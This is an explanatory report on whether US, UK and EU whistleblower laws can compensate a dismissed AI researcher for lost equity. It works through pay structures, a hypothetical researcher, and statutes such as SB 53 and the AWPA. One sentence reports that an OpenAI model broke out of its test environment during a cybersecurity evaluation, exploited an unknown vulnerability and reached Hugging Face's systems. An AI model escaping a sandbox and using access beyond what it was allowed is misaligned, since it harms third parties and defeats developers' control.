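# Retaliation Remedies and Lost Equity: Whether the Law Can Compensate a Dismissed AI Researcher

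## How AI researchers are paid and what a dismissal takes away

In employment law, retaliation means punishing an employee for a legally protected act, such as reporting a danger or a violation. The punishment is often dismissal, but it can also be a demotion, a suspension, a threat, or blacklisting with other employers. US federal and state laws forbid retaliation in many settings and give the employee a claim against the employer. The remedy is what a court or agency can order on that claim, such as money or a return to the job.

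For most workers, the remedy for unlawful dismissal is based on wages. The employer owes the pay they missed, sometimes doubled, and may have to reinstate them. Researchers at companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, also earn a salary, but many hold company stock worth far more, and a dismissal can take much of that stock away. These researchers are among the few people who could notice a dangerous flaw in a system before its release, and lawmakers have begun to write protections for them. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and in May of that year Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA). Whether such laws can compensate a dismissed researcher depends on what the researcher loses, and therefore on how these companies pay.

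### What wage remedies are for

Remedies for retaliation basically aim to put the employee where they would have been without it, which lawyers call make-whole relief. Reinstatement gives the job back. Back pay covers the pay and benefits lost between the retaliation and the judgment, less what the employee earned elsewhere. Front pay covers losses after the judgment when the employee cannot go back to the job.

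Suppose a plant technician who earns $90,000 a year and owns no company stock loses the job after reporting a gas leak, then earns $50,000 elsewhere in the two years before judgment. Back pay is $180,000 minus that $50,000, or $130,000, plus interest and lost benefits. With that money and the old job back, the technician is roughly where they would have been without the dismissal. Back pay works here because the employer cannot take back wages it has already paid, the technician's future wages would have stayed the same, and another employer will usually pay something close to them. If a statute doubles the award, the extra money partly compensates for harms the calculation leaves out, such as a worse next job.

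The other aim is to make retaliation costly enough to deter employers. An employer can weigh what it gains from dismissing a troublesome employee against what it will probably have to pay, and an award that looks generous to the employee may still be small to the employer.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the federal bill from two non-profit groups that support it, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that both aims are hard to achieve at AI companies. They argue that a remedy covering 20–30% of the economic harm does not make anyone whole, and that a payout of $600,000 is negligible for a company spending $6 billion a year on stock for its staff. They add that the law can do harm before any retaliation takes place, because a researcher who cannot tell whether a court would count unvested stock may say nothing. They do not explain how they derived the 20–30%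 range, so it should not be given much weight. As the pay figures below suggest, the true share depends heavily on how the stock price has changed since the company granted the stock.

### Options, RSUs and vesting

Equity here means any stake in the company that an employee receives as pay. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, the exercise price, which a company normally sets at the share's appraised value on the day of the grant. If the exercise price is $3 and the share later trades at $83, exercising the option gains the holder $80. If the share falls to $2, the holder does not exercise the option. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the holder meets the vesting conditions. The holder pays nothing for the share, so an RSU is worth $83 when the share trades at $83. OpenAI has also used profit participation units, which give the holder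 a claim on profits instead of a conventional share. Gitau and colleagues describe its pay as a mix of these units and RSUs.

Vesting is the schedule by which employees earn the right to keep granted stock by staying employed. US technology companies commonly use a four-year schedule. Nothing vests during the first year, a quarter of the grant vests at the end of that year, and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly instalments. Some private companies also require a stock exchange listing or a sale of the company before RSUs vest, so an employee can work the full four years and still have no shares.

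A vested option is only a right to buy shares. An employee who stays can often wait years to exercise it, but one who leaves has a limited window, commonly about 90 days, before it expires. Exercising the option means paying the exercise price, and often tax on the gain, even if the holder has not sold any shares.

Employees owe tax on RSUs when the shares arrive, but the company can withhold some of the shares to cover it. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, withheld about a quarter of the shares on RSUs that vested in the six weeks after March 31, 2026, and paid about $460 million in cash in connection with the tax, according to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

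### Turning the stock into money

Until a company lists, its employees hold illiquid equity, meaning stock that they own but cannot freely sell. Both securities law and contracts with the company restrict sales. The law firm Cooley's template for the relevant part of a prospectus classes shares from options and RSUs as "restricted securities", which the holder can sell to the public only after a registration or under a specific exemption. As for contracts, Anthropic warned would-be buyers and sellers in May 2026 that it does not permit special-purpose vehicles, companies that pool investors' money for a single purchase, to buy its stock. Many such vehicles claimed to hold some anyway. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) predicted little enforcement, but an employee with a career to protect has more reason than an outside fund to obey the rule.

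Employees of private companies usually sell their stock through a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company in which holders may sell some of their shares. The company buys the shares itself or brings in investors to do so. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cites a count by the technology news site The Information of at least eight such sales at OpenAI in five years, worth more than $9 billion to its employees. Wilson adds that staff press for these sales because, as a company stays private for longer, they may owe tax on stock they have had no chance to sell.

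OpenAI held another share sale in August 2026, of about $7 billion, after sales of $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), OpenAI bought the shares itself this time, from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. Anthropic ran its first buyback in May 2025, after investors had valued it at $58 billion, and arranged another sale early in 2026, after a funding round at $350 billion. The second sale was smaller than the $5–6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some employees preferred to wait for a stock market listing.

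Insiders normally can't sell their shares right after a stock market listing either, because they agree to a waiting period called a lock-up, which usually lasts 180 days (Fortune, 2026). When it ends, a glut of shares tends to reach the market and push the price down, so the banks that run listings have steered large technology companies toward releasing shares in stages. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, staged its releases. According to BNN Bloomberg (2026), blocks of 7% came free at five points between 70 and 135 days after the listing, and another 28% came free after an earnings report. One release of 10% depended on the share price being at least 30% above the offer price. Any remaining shares came free on day 180.

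Anthropic's calendar is longer. It listed on November 19, 2026, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the releases in the company's prospectus. On the first trading day, current and former employees and consultants, officers, and directors who are not founders could sell up to 315 million shares. Up to 303 million more are released on each of December 15 and January 5, and up to 353 million on each of January 19 and February 2. That makes about 1.6 billion shares in 76 days. Another 1.7 billion follow the company's annual results, and further batches come out over the next year. The lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares in all, most of which belong to investors and founders or do not yet exist because they depend on options, RSUs and convertible notes.

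Because of restrictions on selling, a researcher with $10 million of stock on paper may be able to spend very little of it in a given month. This makes equity hard to rely on for someone who has just lost a salary. The restrictions also matter when the researcher has a limited time to exercise stock options.

### How much stock the staff hold

Anthropic's listing gives the clearest figures. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. At the offer price of $83, the options were worth an average of $80.09 each on exercise, or about $144 billion in total. The other awards add at least $91 billion if each stands for one share. The total of roughly $235 billion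 is close to the combined employee windfall of $232 billion that Compton (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*.

Divided among 5,300 people, that would be about $44 million each. This average is misleading because former employees may hold part of the total and the earliest recruits hold a great deal of it. Cameron cites a more useful outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees, about half the staff, held more than $10 million each, and 600 early ones held more than $100 million each.

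Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. The cash part comes to between $240,000 and $312,000 a year, and doubling it gives 86–112% of the engineer's total annual pay, stock included. But pay surveys generally count stock at about its value when the company granted it, whereas a dismissed employee loses it at today's value, and at Anthropic the offer price was more than 28 times the average exercise price. Doubled back pay can therefore come close to compensating an employee whose stock has stayed flat since the grant, but not one whose stock has multiplied.

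The best public figure for OpenAI is an average of $1.5 million in stock-based compensation per employee in 2025, which Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, takes from the Wall Street Journal. Across a workforce of about 4,000, that is about $6 billion a year, or 46% of the company's revenue. Salaries for many roles start at a little over $200,000. NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation* repeats the Journal's finding that OpenAI's average was 34 times that of 18 other large technology companies around the time they listed. For OpenAI's British arm, Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, most of it salaries and share awards. All of these are yearly costs to the company, and an employee who has kept several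 years' grants through a rising valuation will hold much more than one year's average.

xAI no longer has stock of its own. SpaceX took over three xAI equity plans in the merger, so awards under them now lead to SpaceX shares. At the end of March 2026 SpaceX had about 134 million options outstanding on its Class A shares, at an average exercise price of $27.65, and 358 million on its Class B shares, at $8.22. It also had about 129 million RSUs, worth some $17.5 billion at the $135 offer price. Those totals cover rocket engineers and executives as well as AI researchers, and nobody can derive a typical xAI holding from them.

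### How a dismissal takes equity away

The first thing a dismissed researcher loses is unvested stock. Vesting stops when employment ends, and the unvested stock lapses, usually without the employer having to allege misconduct. Such forfeitures are common. Between March 31 and May 11, 2026, people at SpaceX forfeited about 10.1 million RSUs and 9 million options, which would have been worth about $2.5 billion at the offer price, after subtracting the exercise prices. These totals do not separate resignations from dismissals, or lawful dismissals from unlawful ones. But they show how an employer can cause a very large loss just by ending someone's job before their stock vests.

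Vested options survive an ordinary dismissal, but the former employee then has perhaps 90 days to exercise them and must find the money for the exercise price and any tax. If the company is private, there may be no tender offer in that time. If it has just listed, a 180-day lock-up may mean that the holder has to pay for the shares, and owes tax on the gain, before they can sell enough shares to raise the money. Someone without savings or a lender can therefore lose options they have fully earned.

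A for-cause forfeiture clause cancels equity, sometimes including vested equity, when a company dismisses an employee for misconduct, and the company is the first to decide what counts as misconduct. Employers and employees often disagree about the reason for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute at OpenAI, which fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, only weeks after she had opposed the release of a product and warned about risks to children. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her warnings and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Where a for-cause clause applies, the employer's account of such a dispute determines what happens to the stock until a court or arbitrator rules otherwise.

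Some contracts let the company buy back a former employee's shares. If it pays market value, the holder loses only later growth, but if it pays the original purchase price, the holder can lose nearly all the shares' value. In the weeks after March 31, 2026, SpaceX repurchased about 660,000 Class A shares at an average of $105.32 and 9.6 million Class B shares at an average of $1.10, shortly before offering Class A shares at $135. The most likely explanation for the lower price is that SpaceX used a contractual right to buy back shares, perhaps unvested ones, for what the holders had paid, but the figures don't show who the holders were or what terms applied.

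A former employee who is left out of a tender offer can also keep every share and still be unable to sell. The employee has no cancelled grant to point to in a lawsuit, but still bears the risk of a fall in price while former colleagues sell for cash. OpenAI let former employees into its August 2026 sale, but unless the contract gives them a right to take part, they depend on the company choosing to include them each time.

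### OpenAI's exit papers

The best-known case of equity pressure at an AI company is OpenAI's treatment of departing employees, which the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024. OpenAI gave them 60 days to sign a general release, a document giving up legal claims against the company, or lose their vested profit participation units. The release contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and forbade signers to mention that the agreement existed.

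Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues say he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses unless the obligation was mutual. CNBC reported the following month that OpenAI had also promised former employees the same terms as current ones in tender offers. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to press coverage and say that the law offered little protection. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which complained of broad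 confidentiality agreements.

A remedy that doubles lost wages would not have helped Kokotajlo, who had none to claim because he had resigned. His only potential loss was equity he had already earned. It is also unclear whether the exit terms were retaliation, since they applied to people leaving the company whether or not they had reported anything. A law that forbids only punishment for a protected act could miss a term that secures every departing employee's silence in advance.

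### Researcher R

This report uses a hypothetical case to compare remedies in dollars. R is a researcher at an invented AI company, and the share price is Anthropic's offer price of $83. R earns $400,000 a year and holds 100,000 vested options with an exercise price of $3, along with 100,000 RSUs that would vest over the next two years. The company dismisses R for reporting a danger, and R spends two years out of work with no other earnings.

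| R's loss | Dismissal without cause | Dismissal for cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wages: 2 years × $400,000 | $0.8m | $0.8m |
| RSUs: 100,000 × $83 | $8.3m | $8.3m |
| Options: 100,000 × ($83 − $3) | none, if R exercises in time | $8.0m |
| **Total** | **$9.1m** | **$17.1m** |
| Doubled wages | $1.6m | $1.6m |
| Share of the loss covered | about 18% | about 9% |

These figures are based on a constant share price and exclude tax, interest and benefits. R's stock is worth $16.3 million before the dismissal, which is not extravagant for the industry. Anthropic's average is $44 million, and up to half of its staff may have held more than $10 million at the listing. The result is very sensitive to the share price, and R's uncompensated loss would be much smaller if the stock had not risen. Doubled wages would cover all of R's loss if the shares traded at $8 or less in a dismissal without cause, or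 at $5.50 or less in a dismissal for cause.

The left-hand column also assumes that R can afford to exercise the options. The shares cost $300,000, and if the $8.0 million gain counts as ordinary income, federal tax at the top rate of 37% adds close to $3 million. If the shares are freely tradable, R can sell some to pay the bill. Under a lock-up, R has to raise up to $3.3 million without a salary. If R can't, the options expire and R loses $17.1 million, the same as in a dismissal for cause.

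Wages are an even worse measure of the loss if R returns to work in less than two years, which may well happen given R's skills. If R finds a job at the same salary after six months, lost wages fall to $0.2 million and the doubled award to $0.4 million, but the old RSUs are still gone. A new employer would probably grant stock too, though at today's price, so the new grant would not include the growth that made the old one valuable. Fore quotes an investor's range of $2 million to $4 million for research scientists at a startup in its fourth major funding round. If such a grant vested evenly over four years, R would receive between $0.75 million and $1.5 million of it in the remaining eighteen months. R's loss in a dismissal without cause would then be $7.0 million to $7.75 million, and doubled wages would cover less than 6% of it.

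Once the company cancels R's RSUs, it no longer owes R shares worth $8.3 million, about five times the doubled-wage award. It will have to spend some of that on stock for R's replacement. Even so, a remedy that ignores the RSUs could leave the company better off for having dismissed R, at least before legal fees and any damage to its reputation.

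## Finding the law that applies and what it pays

The United States has no general law against retaliation by private employers. Congress has passed separate statutes for separate industries, often after a scandal, and each protects certain reports made to certain people. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of danger, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that only government employees can use it. Before working out an award, R therefore has to establish who the employer is, what R reported, and to whom, because a change in any of these facts can reduce the award from $1.6 million to nothing.

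Suppose R is an employee in California who tests models for dangerous abilities at a company that recently listed on a stock exchange. R tells a manager in writing that a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon and that the company should not release it. R does not allege that the company has broken a law or misled anyone, and contacts nobody outside the company. This is a natural report for a safety researcher to make, but American law mostly protects people who report that someone has broken a rule.

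### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers companies that have registered securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file reports with it, along with the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. It protects an employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule or of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee can report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can move the case to federal court if the department takes more than 180 days to decide it.

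An employee who wins is entitled to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". The Act lists reinstatement, back pay with interest, and special damages, which include legal costs. Two federal appeals courts have read special damages to include emotional distress. On wages alone, R would receive $0.8 million if the report had concerned one of the listed kinds of fraud or breach, but R reported a danger and so receives nothing.

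The same knowledge could also support a report of possible securities fraud. R would have made such a report if the company's prospectus assured investors that every model passes safety tests before release, and R told the manager that the company had skipped the tests and was misleading its investors. R must have believed and reported this at the time, so a lawyer cannot add the claim about investors after the dismissal.

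The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 pays more. It provides reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs, though not special damages. But it only protects people who have reported a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. The Supreme Court settled this in Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC, and lost his job. The Court held unanimously that he was not a whistleblower under the Act. R also told only a manager, so R could not claim double back pay even if the report had been about fraud. Going to the SEC after the dismissal would not help, because the SEC's rules require a written report before the retaliation.

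A researcher who suspects that the company is misleading investors therefore does best to tell both a manager and the SEC. Telling both preserves both claims and raises the wages-only award from $0.8 million to $1.6 million.

### What a stock exchange listing changes

Researchers at Anthropic came under Sarbanes-Oxley when the company listed in November 2026. xAI's staff were already covered through SpaceX, which listed that June. A company that lists must also tell investors much more, in a prospectus and then in regular reports, so something a safety researcher knows is more likely to contradict a public statement. Listing does not help a researcher whose report is only about danger.

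OpenAI was still private when it bought back staff stock in August 2026, and there is no sign that it has listed since. Its researchers can still use Dodd-Frank, which does not require the employer to be a public company. The rules against securities fraud also apply when private companies sell securities. In July 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the SEC about the company's restrictive confidentiality agreements.

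Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect a researcher at a private company in narrow circumstances. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court extended the Act to employees of private contractors that work for public companies. OpenAI sells its services to many public companies, so one of its researchers could argue that the Act applies. But some lower courts have required the suspected fraud to involve the public company itself, and a complaint about OpenAI's own models would rarely meet that test.

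### California's two statutes

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, applies to both listed and private employers. It protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of federal, state or local law. They can report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. In a guide to the section, Smith (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 2014 expressly protects internal reports, even if reporting is part of the employee's job. This matters for R, who is paid to find dangers. Smith adds that an employee can sue without first filing an agency complaint.

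Whistleblower Network News' *California Passes Bill with Whistleblower-Friendly Anti-Retaliation Provisions* lists reinstatement, back pay, benefits and damages as remedies. The legislature later added attorney's fees. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) also lists a civil penalty of $10,000. Counting only wages, R would receive $0.8 million, the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

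The problem for R is again what R reported. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, notes that section 1102.5 does not protect someone who reports a danger that involves no violation of law, as is often the case with new AI risks. The section also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to run safety evaluations and to find flaws in their models by attacking them.

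SB 53 partly fills this gap by imposing new duties on companies. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false statements about those risks. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties. If R's findings mean that the framework rules out releasing a model, R can report the planned release as a breach of the framework, and therefore of state law.

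In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is probably too short now. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so SpaceX's takeover of xAI should make xAI a large developer too. Anthropic published a compliance framework under the law in December 2025, which suggests it considers itself covered.

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, which protects some reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a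 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however large.

R's warning about a biological weapon fits the definition, but many other serious warnings would not. Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this would have been warning of an autonomous cyberattack, but would have struggled to show a risk of $1 billion in damage.

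Section 1107.1 also covers few people. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if the access causes injury or property loss. LawAI thinks a broad reading could therefore cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. R, who tests models for dangerous abilities, should qualify, but a colleague who trains the models and notices the same danger might not.

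The permitted recipients are the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate. R told a manager, which is enough. Whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority is unclear, and a journalist is not a permitted recipient. Section 1107.1 also forbids contracts that prevent protected reports, so OpenAI could not have used its old non-disparagement agreement to stop a covered employee from warning the attorney general. The ban would not have covered the agreement's limits on public criticism, because the section gives no right to criticise a company in public.

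### Whether section 1107.1 gives damages

R's report, as R made it, meets the conditions of section 1107.1 and of no other statute discussed so far. But the section's full text on FindLaw provides for only two remedies, attorney's fees and injunctions. It does not mention damages, back pay or permanent reinstatement.

Commentators disagree about what relief is available. LawAI expects a whistleblower who sues to be entitled to damages, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* tells employers that covered employees can seek damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law does not specify back pay, restored benefits, or compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts litigation over the available relief. None of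 the three sets out a full argument, but the wording of the Labor Code supports arguments on both sides.

Several points support reading the section to allow damages. It refers to "a civil action brought pursuant to this section" and deals separately with petitions for temporary injunctions. It also sets the burden of proof for a civil action and awards legal fees to a plaintiff who wins. It would be odd if an employee who proved an unlawful dismissal could recover those fees but nothing for the lost job. California's Civil Code also gives anyone harmed by another person's unlawful act a general right to damages. Section 1102.5 doesn't list damages either, but employees regularly recover them under it.

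The comparison with section 1102.5 also gives employers their best argument against damages. Employees who sue under that section can rely on section 1105, which preserves their right to damages for violations of "this chapter". Section 1105 is in Chapter 5 of that part of the Labor Code, but the legislature put SB 53's sections in a new Chapter 5.1. An employer can therefore argue that lawmakers copied the older law's provision on fees and added one on injunctions, but did not copy the one on damages. Section 1107.1 makes its remedies "cumulative", but this does not settle the question, because the word preserves remedies under other laws without creating new ones.

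The damages reading seems stronger, mainly because the alternative leaves a successful plaintiff with so little. But the section only took effect on January 1, 2026, so courts have had little time to rule on it. R may also be able to seek relief from the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces the Labor Code. Section 1107.1 refers to administrative proceedings and to the procedure for reviewing the Commissioner's retaliation citations. In retaliation cases, the Commissioner can order reinstatement and payment of lost wages.

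A careful lawyer would add a claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, which California's Supreme Court recognised in Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield (1980). The claim comes from case law, not statute, and allows ordinary tort damages. Luskin argues that it already gives AI employees in California significant rights, without SB 53's demanding thresholds. R would still have to identify a public policy expressed in a statute or constitution, and section 1107.1 is an obvious candidate. If a court agreed, R could recover $0.8 million in wages under either reading of the section. If it rejected both this claim and the damages reading, and the Commissioner did not act, R could win the case but receive only attorney's fees and an injunction.

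### New York

R's position would be simpler in New York. Labor Law section 740, which the state expanded in January 2022, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths, applies to every private employer, and covers former employees and many individual contractors. R can report to a supervisor or a public body, but is generally expected to try to notify the employer before going to a public body.

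The remedies include reinstatement or front pay, compensation for lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", and legal costs. A court can also award punitive damages for wilful or malicious retaliation. R would have two years to sue, and the wages-only award would be $0.8 million. But the law protects people who work in New York, and R cannot use it from California just because the company also has a New York office. Two colleagues who raise the same concern with the same manager can therefore have quite different claims if they work in different states.

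### The bills in Congress

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA), would give employees across the country protection closer to New York's, with a larger award. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any business. It would protect them for reporting a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress.

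R's report probably qualifies, because R objected to a planned release, and going ahead with it would be a failure to respond to the danger. The wording leaves some doubt about first warnings, because an employee who reports a danger before the company has had a chance to respond has not, strictly speaking, reported a failure. A court might well excuse this, since the employee only needs a reasonable belief, but the drafters could easily remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself. The bill does not protect reports to the press. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, would protect them when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

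An employee who won under AWPA would receive reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, and any other remedy the court or the Labor Department considered appropriate. Compensatory damages "shall include" legal costs, and the word "include" suggests that they can cover other losses too. For wages alone, R would receive $1.6 million. AWPA would double back pay, as Dodd-Frank does, even for an employee who told only a manager and whose complaint had nothing to do with securities.

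Much as under Sarbanes-Oxley, R would first complain to the Labor Department and could seek a federal jury trial if the department was slow. R would have longer to sue, with a limit of six years from the retaliation or three years from when R knew or should have known the key facts, and an outer limit of ten years. The employer could not use a contract to take these rights away or to force R into arbitration first. Luskin notes that SB 53, by contrast, permits arbitration agreements.

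The bill has support from both parties but has made little visible progress. Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) names six Senate sponsors, three from each party. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on May 15, 2025, and PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows no activity since. The companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

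In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by filing nearly identical text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment added contractors, but AWPA's text already covers them. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists the amendment as SA 6115, "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators could take it up later. It was one of more than 200 amendments filed that day, so the filing alone is weak evidence of its prospects.

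The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. Both chambers' armed services committees were still receiving requests about the legislation in October, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The whistleblower text becomes law only if it is in the final version that both chambers pass, and there was no sign by early December that this had happened.

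The Great American AI Act is a much wider proposal for regulating AI. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who also sponsors AWPA in the House, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) predicted a difficult path through Congress and noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements. The Act was still a draft in August, when Sayidali and colleagues compared the proposals, and it had not become law by early December.

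Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the same main remedies as AWPA, including double back pay. But the draft protects employees and contractors only when they report a violation of federal AI law. R would receive $1.6 million for reporting that the company had broken the draft's rules on safety frameworks, but would receive nothing if the reported danger did not involve a violation.

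The draft could even leave R worse off than today. For three years it would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would survive, because they apply to all industries, and so would common-law claims such as wrongful discharge. Section 1107.1 might not, since it applies only to developers of frontier models. If it were overridden, R would lose the one California statute that protects a report of danger alone, which is also the most obvious statute to support the wrongful discharge claim.

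### Britain and the European Union

AI companies also employ researchers abroad, and those who work in Britain or the EU would normally claim under local law. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it was a protected disclosure. A disclosure can qualify if the worker reasonably believes that it concerns a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to the health or safety of any individual, and that it is in the public interest. R's report to a manager would qualify, and R would not have to show that the danger threatened a minimum number of people.

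Compensation for an ordinary unfair dismissal has long been capped at the lower of a year's pay and a fixed sum of a little over £100,000. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for the cap's removal, but it has never applied to whistleblowing dismissals. In those cases, a tribunal awards what it considers just and equitable in view of the loss, including future loss, and can reduce the award by up to 25% if the employee made the disclosure in bad faith. It does not double wages or add punitive damages for the dismissal. R's wages-only award is therefore about $0.8 million, plus a small basic award that depends on age and length of service.

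Awards can be much larger than the ordinary cap. Alexander Osipov, the chief executive of an oil exploration company, won more than £1.7 million after the company dismissed him for whistleblowing. In 2018 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that two directors were personally liable, along with the company, for his losses from the dismissal. Personal liability helps when the former employer can't pay, as in Osipov's case.

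The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to provide "full compensation" for the damage a whistleblower suffers. Its preamble mentions lost past wages, future loss of income, the cost of changing occupation, legal and medical expenses, and pain and suffering. The Directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders and former staff. It protects reports made through a company's internal channel or to a public authority. Unlike the American statutes discussed here, it also protects reports to the public in some circumstances.

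The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas that the Directive covers. These areas include compliance with the EU's AI Act from August 2, 2026. A danger alone isn't enough, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale harm to public health and safety. If R reasonably believes that the company is about to release a model without dealing with the biological weapons risk, R can report that as a breach of this duty.

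A directive binds governments, so R would sue under the national law that puts it into effect, and these laws differ on full compensation. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European base, limits compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal to five years' pay. If "pay" meant salary alone, the limit would be $2.0 million, which is more than R's $0.8 million in wages but far below R's total loss of $9.1 million in a dismissal without cause. Such a limit is hard to reconcile with a promise of full compensation, and R could argue that it breaches the Directive.

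### What each law would pay R

The table applies each law to R's two years of lost wages, leaving out stock, interest, legal costs and any other damages. The award column shows what R would receive if R met the law's conditions. The last column shows how the law applies to the report R actually made.

| Law | Who can use it | What they must report | To whom | Award on wages | Does R's report qualify? |
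|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of companies with registered securities | Listed kinds of fraud, breach of SEC rules | Manager, federal agency, Congress | $0.8m | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Staff of listed or private companies | Breach of securities law | SEC | $1.6m | No |
| California section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Breach of any law | Manager, government agency | $0.8m | Only if the danger is also a breach |
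| California section 1107.1 | Safety-related employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic danger, breach of SB 53 | Manager, attorney general, federal authority | $0.8m, or nothing if the section gives no damages | Yes |
| New York section 740 | Employees and many contractors in New York | Breach of law, substantial and specific danger | Supervisor, public body | $0.8m | Yes, if R works there |
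| AWPA and the defence-bill amendment (not law) | Employees and contractors | Breach of federal law, failure to respond to a danger, security lapse | Manager, federal agency, Congress | $1.6m | Probably |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Breach of federal AI law | Any lawful recipient | $1.6m | Only if the danger is also a breach |
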